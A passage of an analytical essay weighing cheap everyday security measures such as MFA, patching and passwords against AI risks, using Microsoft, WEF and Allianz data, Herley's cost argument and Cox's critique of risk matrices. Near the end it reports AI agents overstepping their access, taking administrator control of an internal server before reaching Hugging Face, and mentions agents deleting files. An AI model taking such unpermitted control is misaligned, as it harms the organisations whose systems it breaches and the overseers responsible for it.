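The best evidence that a cheap remedy works comes from Microsoft. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated how often intruders took over business accounts with and without MFA. Microsoft cannot count these cases directly, because many victims change their password and tell nobody. Instead, specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions from 22 April to 22 September 2022. They confirmed that intruders had taken over 1,525 accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it. The researchers then used a random sample of all accounts to estimate what proportion of the true total these confirmed cases represented:

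estimated total = confirmed cases / proportion confirmed.

Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many people take illegal drugs. The proportion was about 2.6% for accounts with MFA, which gives roughly 59,000 compromised accounts, and about 0.21% for accounts without it, which gives roughly 7.1 million. As shares of all accounts, these totals are 0.0079% and 1.0071%, so

reduction in risk = 1 − 0.0079/1.0071 ≈ 99.2%.

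Intruders took over about 1,007 of every 100,000 accounts without MFA and 8 of every 100,000 with it. Meyer and colleagues also report that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed safe, but this is weaker evidence for MFA than it seems, because almost 99% of accounts without MFA stayed safe too. Their finding that 99.17% of the compromised accounts lacked MFA is also weaker than it seems, because if nobody used MFA, the share would be 100% even if MFA were useless.

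The researchers also looked at 7,861 accounts with MFA on which an attacker had tried a leaked password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attempts, leaving about 113 break-ins. Codes sent by text message stopped 98.3% of the attempts and Microsoft's own app stopped 99.0%, so a user who moves from a password alone to text messages already gets most of the benefit. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective than the app because they compare the failure rates, which were 1.66% and about 1%.

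These results probably overstate the benefit of MFA somewhat. Nobody assigned MFA to accounts at random, and an organisation that requires it may also have better monitoring or more careful staff. Microsoft also sells the login service and the app. The data come from 2022, and attackers have had four years to adapt.

How well MFA works depends heavily on the type of attack. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of personal accounts, in which login challenges and MFA stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. This affects the claim that basic security also blunts AI-assisted attacks, because AI could make more attacks targeted. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, of which 900 are automated, 90 are bulk phishing and 10 are targeted. At Google's rates, about 6 get through. If AI lets the criminals tailor all 90 bulk messages to their victims,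 there are 100 targeted attacks and about 24 get through. MFA would still stop more than 97% of the attempts, but the criminals would get into four times as many accounts.

The claim about AI-assisted attacks therefore holds best for attackers who try bad logins in bulk, as in the FortiGate campaign.

### What the remedies cost

Known security fixes do little good until someone applies them, which can take months. Verizon found that outside suppliers resolved half of the findings of missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication (MFA) in their cloud accounts within a month, but only 23% of suppliers fixed all of theirs. Resolving half of the findings of weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. One likely reason for the difference is that an administrator can turn on MFA with a setting, but has to find out who uses an old account before removing its access.

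Patching takes even more labour. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. Verizon found that 60% to 70% of instances were still open a week after detection, in every year it examined and however mature the organisation was. It suggests this may be close to the fastest organisations can go. If so, almost no firm can follow advice to patch everything at once.

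Users' time is also a cost, and security advice rarely counts it. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore password advice are often acting rationally. Suppose that an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. If everyone has to spend more than a second a day on a precaution, it wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. Herley's general condition is

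cost of the advice < Δ*p* × *H*,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm to a victim.

Herley estimated that phishing cost Americans about $60 million a year in direct losses, or 33 cents for each of 180 million online adults. A person on the minimum wage earns 33 cents in less than three minutes. If they all spent a minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage.

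Herley's figures for losses are now old, and they cover mainly stolen money, not harms such as the exposure of a medical record. Some of his judgements are also out of date. He considered a separate password for every site a minor gain, because a typical user would have had to remember 3.9 times as many passwords. Since then, automated login attempts with leaked passwords have made reuse a serious danger, and people who use a password manager have few passwords to remember. Herley did write that much or even most of the advice is beneficial, and that the mistake is to ignore the effort it demands of users.

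Applying his condition to MFA gives a more favorable result. If an employee spends ten seconds on a second factor on each of 230 working days, that takes 38 minutes a year, worth $38 at $60 an hour. Meyer and colleagues' estimates imply that MFA lowers an account's chance of compromise by about 2.4 percentage points a year, so it pays for itself if a compromised account costs more than about $1,600. MFA is clearly worthwhile for the earlier company that lost $5,000 per intrusion, but not for an account that a user could lose without much trouble. Asking for the second factor once a week instead of every day would lower the threshold to about a fifth of that amount.

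### Whether AI draws attention away from the basics

The claim that attention to AI displaces everyday security is the hardest of the four to support. It would require evidence that firms did less work on logins or updates because they were busy with AI. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), a survey report, found that the share of organisations with a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% to 64% in a year. This is a large increase in attention to AI, but it does not show that those organisations did less work on everyday security.

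This rise may not be connected to the fall in patching that Verizon recorded over roughly the same period. Verizon attributes that fall mainly to the growing number of flaws. Organisations seem to have done more patching and still fallen behind. They fixed about 64 million instances of flaws before those flaws reached the government's list, 30% more than the year before.

Work on AI security could still plausibly take effort away from password security. Herley cites research by Beautement and colleagues on what they call a compliance budget, the limited effort that employees will put into following security rules. If a company adds ten rules about chatbots, its staff may follow the password rules less carefully. But the World Economic Forum recommends strong authentication as a way to protect AI systems, so money budgeted for AI security may also go toward better logins.

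### The case for AI

People who would put AI first argue that the danger is growing fast, the defences are immature, the harm could be irreversible, and few people are working to prevent it.

AISI's tests are strong evidence that AI systems are rapidly getting better at hacking. The best objection to putting AI first for that reason is that reported cybercrime losses have grown far more slowly. Growth in one risk is also seldom a reason to postpone a cheap fix for another. If the invented company's AI losses double every year, they will take three years to reach $8 million, the point at which the restrictions on agents would prevent as much loss per dollar as MFA. The company could introduce MFA long before then.

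The growth of AI losses matters more when a remedy takes time to prepare. If the restrictions take two years to build and the company waits until its AI losses reach $4 million, the losses will have reached $16 million by the time the restrictions work. Starting early also has a drawback, because a defence built for today's agents may not suit later ones.

The World Economic Forum's survey supports the claim about immature defences. Roughly a third of organisations had no process for checking an AI tool before using it, and another 24% checked it only once. Where people have taken few precautions, the first ones are often cheap and effective, as MFA was in the invented company. But immature defences can also mean that nobody yet knows what works. If there is an even chance that the restrictions on agents do nothing, they prevent an average of $2.50 of losses per dollar spent instead of $5.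 That is still better than the further password work, but a company would need a way to check whether the spending had achieved anything. Some of the useful precautions are not new. The World Economic Forum considers managing agents' credentials and permissions as critical as managing those of human users.

Irreversible harm is the most serious of the four reasons, but how much priority the danger deserves depends on what a particular person or organisation can do about it. In the previous section's invented country, a rare disaster had an expected cost of $250 million a year. If an ordinary company could lower the chance of that disaster by one part in a million, it would prevent $250 of expected losses a year. A leading AI developer that could lower it by 1% would prevent $2.5 million. Reducing the same danger can therefore be a poor use of the company's budget but an excellent use of the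 developer's.

The argument that AI should come first because too few people work on it depends on diminishing returns. Where thousands of specialists already work on a problem, one more usually adds less than the first few did. The best objection is that a field may have few workers because nobody knows what useful work to give them. Everyday security is also short of people. In a World Economic Forum survey, 56% of chief executives who rated their company's resilience insufficient named a shortage of cybersecurity skills among the greatest challenges to it, and 63% named a lack of funds. The two fields may not compete much for people, since a technician who sets up logins for a small firm could not easily switch to research on controlling advanced AI.

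### How executives rank the two

Executives have lately moved AI up their lists of worries, but the surveys that record this don't compare AI with passwords. The World Economic Forum's 2026 report used answers from 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries, including 105 chief executives and 316 chief information security officers, who run a company's defences. The survey ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025, before Claude Mythos and the agent break-ins of 2026.

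The survey's best-known result, that 87% of respondents identified AI vulnerabilities as "the fastest-growing cyber risk", comes from a question about whether each of several risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same over the past year. For AI vulnerabilities, 87% said the risk had increased, compared with 77% for online fraud and phishing. Respondents didn't have to say how much a risk had grown, so the result doesn't show which risk grew fastest. If every respondent thought AI risk had risen by 1% and nine in ten thought fraud had doubled, AI would still come first. Another widely quoted figure, that 94% expect AI to be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity, includes change for the better.

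The survey also asked which cyber risks concerned people most for their own organisation.

| Rank | Chief executives | Security chiefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online fraud and phishing | Ransomware |
| 2 | AI vulnerabilities | Supply chain disruption |
| 3 | Exploited software flaws | Exploited software flaws |

Weak passwords were not among the options, so someone worried about them would have had to choose a consequence, such as ransomware or fraud. Loss of control over AI was also not an option in a separate question about generative AI. The most common concern there was data leaks, chosen by 34% of all respondents.

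Chief executives who considered their companies highly resilient ranked AI vulnerabilities first, while those who rated their resilience insufficient ranked them fourth, behind fraud, ransomware and software flaws. The World Economic Forum suggests that the resilient companies are more alert to new risks. Their ranking would also make sense if they had already bought the cheap protections and were looking for the next thing to do, like the invented company after it introduced MFA. The groups were small, so the difference may not support either explanation. The World Economic Forum's percentages for other questions fit groups of 27 and 16 chief executives.

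The insurer Allianz (2026) asked a broader question. In October and November 2025, it asked 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories to name up to three of the most important risks for an industry they knew well. Respondents included Allianz's customers, brokers and staff. Insurance Business' *AI vaults to second-biggest business threat in Allianz Risk Barometer* reports that 42% named cyber incidents, 32% AI and 29% business interruption. AI had ranked tenth the year before.

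Cyber incidents therefore seem to rank above AI, but the two categories do not correspond to the two sides of the debate about passwords and AI. Allianz counted cybercrime, ransomware and data breaches as cyber incidents whatever tools the criminals used, so a break-in by a criminal with an AI assistant would presumably count as one. Its AI category covered problems with introducing the technology, legal liability and misinformation. The percentages also measure how many people put a risk among their top three, not how large they thought it was. Respondents who chose AI as a risk were not necessarily opposed to it. According to Allianz, close to half of respondents thought AI brought their industry more benefits than risks, and a fifth thought the opposite.

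### Why a risk matrix can give the wrong order

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid with an event's probability along one side and its impact along the other. Each box has a rating, such as green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%.

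Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the geometry behind Cox's proof. If risk is probability times impact, all points with the same risk lie on a curve that slopes downward, because a higher impact offsets a lower probability. The boxes in the matrix have vertical and horizontal edges, so an equal-risk curve through the middle of the edge between two boxes with different ratings crosses that edge at an angle. Part of the lower-rated box therefore lies above the curve, and part of the higher-rated box lies below it. Wherever the designer puts the edge, some risks in the lower-rated box are larger than some in the higher-rated one.

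For example, a grid with three rows for probability and three columns for impact might have both scales run from 0 to 1, divided at one third and two thirds. A risk with a probability of 0.35 and an impact of 0.35 falls in the middle box, which is yellow. A risk with a probability of 0.30 and an impact of 0.95 falls in the bottom row, which is green. Multiplying probability by impact gives about 0.12 for the yellow risk and 0.29 for the green one, so the green risk is more than twice as large.

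A better choice of colours would not solve this. Cox set three modest conditions: every red risk should be larger than every green one, a small increase should not turn a green risk directly red, and equal risks should as far as possible have the same colour. He proved that a matrix meets all three only if the whole bottom row and the whole left column are green. The bottom row has to be green because it includes probabilities close to zero, which make the risk close to zero however bad the impact. An AI catastrophe that an analyst considers very unlikely would then be rated green, the same as an unlikely nuisance.

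Risk matrices do worst when likely events are mild and severe ones are rare, which is roughly how people contrast password break-ins with AI disasters. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides both probability and impact at 0.5, and the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every risk. A common but mild password problem might have a probability of 0.70 and an impact of 0.05, while a rare but severe AI accident might have a probability of 0.05 and an impact of 0.70. Both are rated medium, and both have a risk (probability times impact) of 0.035. A third risk with a probability of 0.40 and an impact of 0.35 is rated low because both numbers are below 0.5, but its risk is 0.14, four times as large. Under these assumptions, every low-rated risk is at least as large as every medium-rated one, so the matrix would almost always put such a pair in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the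 time.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox that uses a risk matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first leak medium and the second high, although the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Krisper also criticises turning the ratings into numbers and multiplying them. If "high" probability is 3 and "moderate" impact is 2, the product is 6, but 6 does not stand for any quantity of harm. He recommends estimating ranges for the real quantities instead.

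The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that risk matrices have many limitations, but puts part of the blame for misleading ratings on users who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. In the discussion of its post, Eight to Late defends a quick analysis for projects where a detailed one would not be worth the effort. That seems reasonable for separating obvious dangers from trivial ones. But even a matrix that ranks every risk correctly leaves out the cost of reducing each one, and Cox concluded that its categories cannot guide spending. In the invented company, such a matrix would still rate the remaining $2 million password risk at least as high as the $1 million AI risk, and could lead the company to buy the further password work too early.

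### Households, small firms, AI laboratories and governments

Time is the main limit on what a household can do about security. According to Herley, US federal rules cap a customer's liability for an unauthorized bank transfer at $50 if the customer reports it within two days of discovering it. The bank absorbs most of the loss, so a household gains little from perfect passwords on every account. It gains more by protecting a few important accounts, beginning with email, because anyone who controls the email account can often reset the other passwords. Setting up a second factor and a unique password takes only a few minutes.

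A household should also prepare for deception, which AI makes easier. The $50 limit applies to unauthorized transfers and may not help someone who is tricked into sending the money. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 73% of respondents said that online fraud had affected them or someone in their network during the year. The share who were victims themselves could be much smaller. If each respondent had a network of 100 people, a yearly chance of 1.3% per person would produce the same result. A family can agree to call back on a known number before sending money, which works whether or not the caller's voice is AI-generated. A household can do very little about a loss of control over advanced AI, so the size of that danger hardly affects what it should do first.

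A small firm has more to lose and no bank to refund it. Allianz notes that smaller companies have less to spend on cybersecurity, depend more on outside suppliers and are less able to absorb a successful attack. KNP's collapse after a ransomware attack is a reason for such a firm to consider whether it would survive an attack, as well as the average loss. It should probably begin with MFA, automatic updates and a backup that an intruder on its network cannot reach. The backup helps no matter how the intruder got in, and also if an AI agent deletes the files. The firm's first AI precautions cost little: a rule about what employees may paste into a chatbot, and an agent account that can read the customer database but not change it. If the firm plans to give an agent wide access next week, it should put these restrictions in place before doing the rest of the password work.

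For an AI laboratory, login security is part of AI safety. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the laboratory cannot get the copy back. An everyday failure such as one compromised login could therefore create a permanent AI risk. The benefit of MFA for ordinary accounts is a poor predictor of its benefit for a laboratory, because laboratories attract determined attackers. In the Google study, nearly a quarter of targeted attacks succeeded despite the extra checks. A laboratory needs phishing-resistant logins and strict limits on how much data anyone can copy out, even an employee with a valid password.

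Secure logins would not protect a laboratory from its own agents, which already work inside its systems. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal server days before they reached Hugging Face. The laboratory also has to isolate its tests, monitor its agents and be able to stop them. It should not wait to fix its passwords first, because each day of testing puts other organisations at risk.

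A government has to count losses that a company can ignore. An intruder searched Denmark's population register using the access of a two-person firm, which might have lost little more than a contract. If each of the 8.8 million people affected lost one hour, worth $20, the total would be $176 million. A precaution that was too expensive for the firm could easily have been worthwhile for the country. Governments can correct this mismatch by making firms liable, restricting their access to public data or requiring MFA. Meyer and colleagues recommend turning MFA on by default for business accounts, so that thousands of administrators don't each have to make the same decision.

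Governments have their own everyday security failures to fix. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 23% of public-sector and international organisations rated their cyber resilience insufficient, compared with 11% in the private sector. But a government can also act on AI risks that no single firm has much reason to address, for example by paying for independent tests of new models or requiring developers to report incidents. Laws and testing institutes take years to set up, so a government that waits for large losses will start too late. It can work on both problems at once, because the officials who secure the population register are rarely the ones who could test an advanced AI model.
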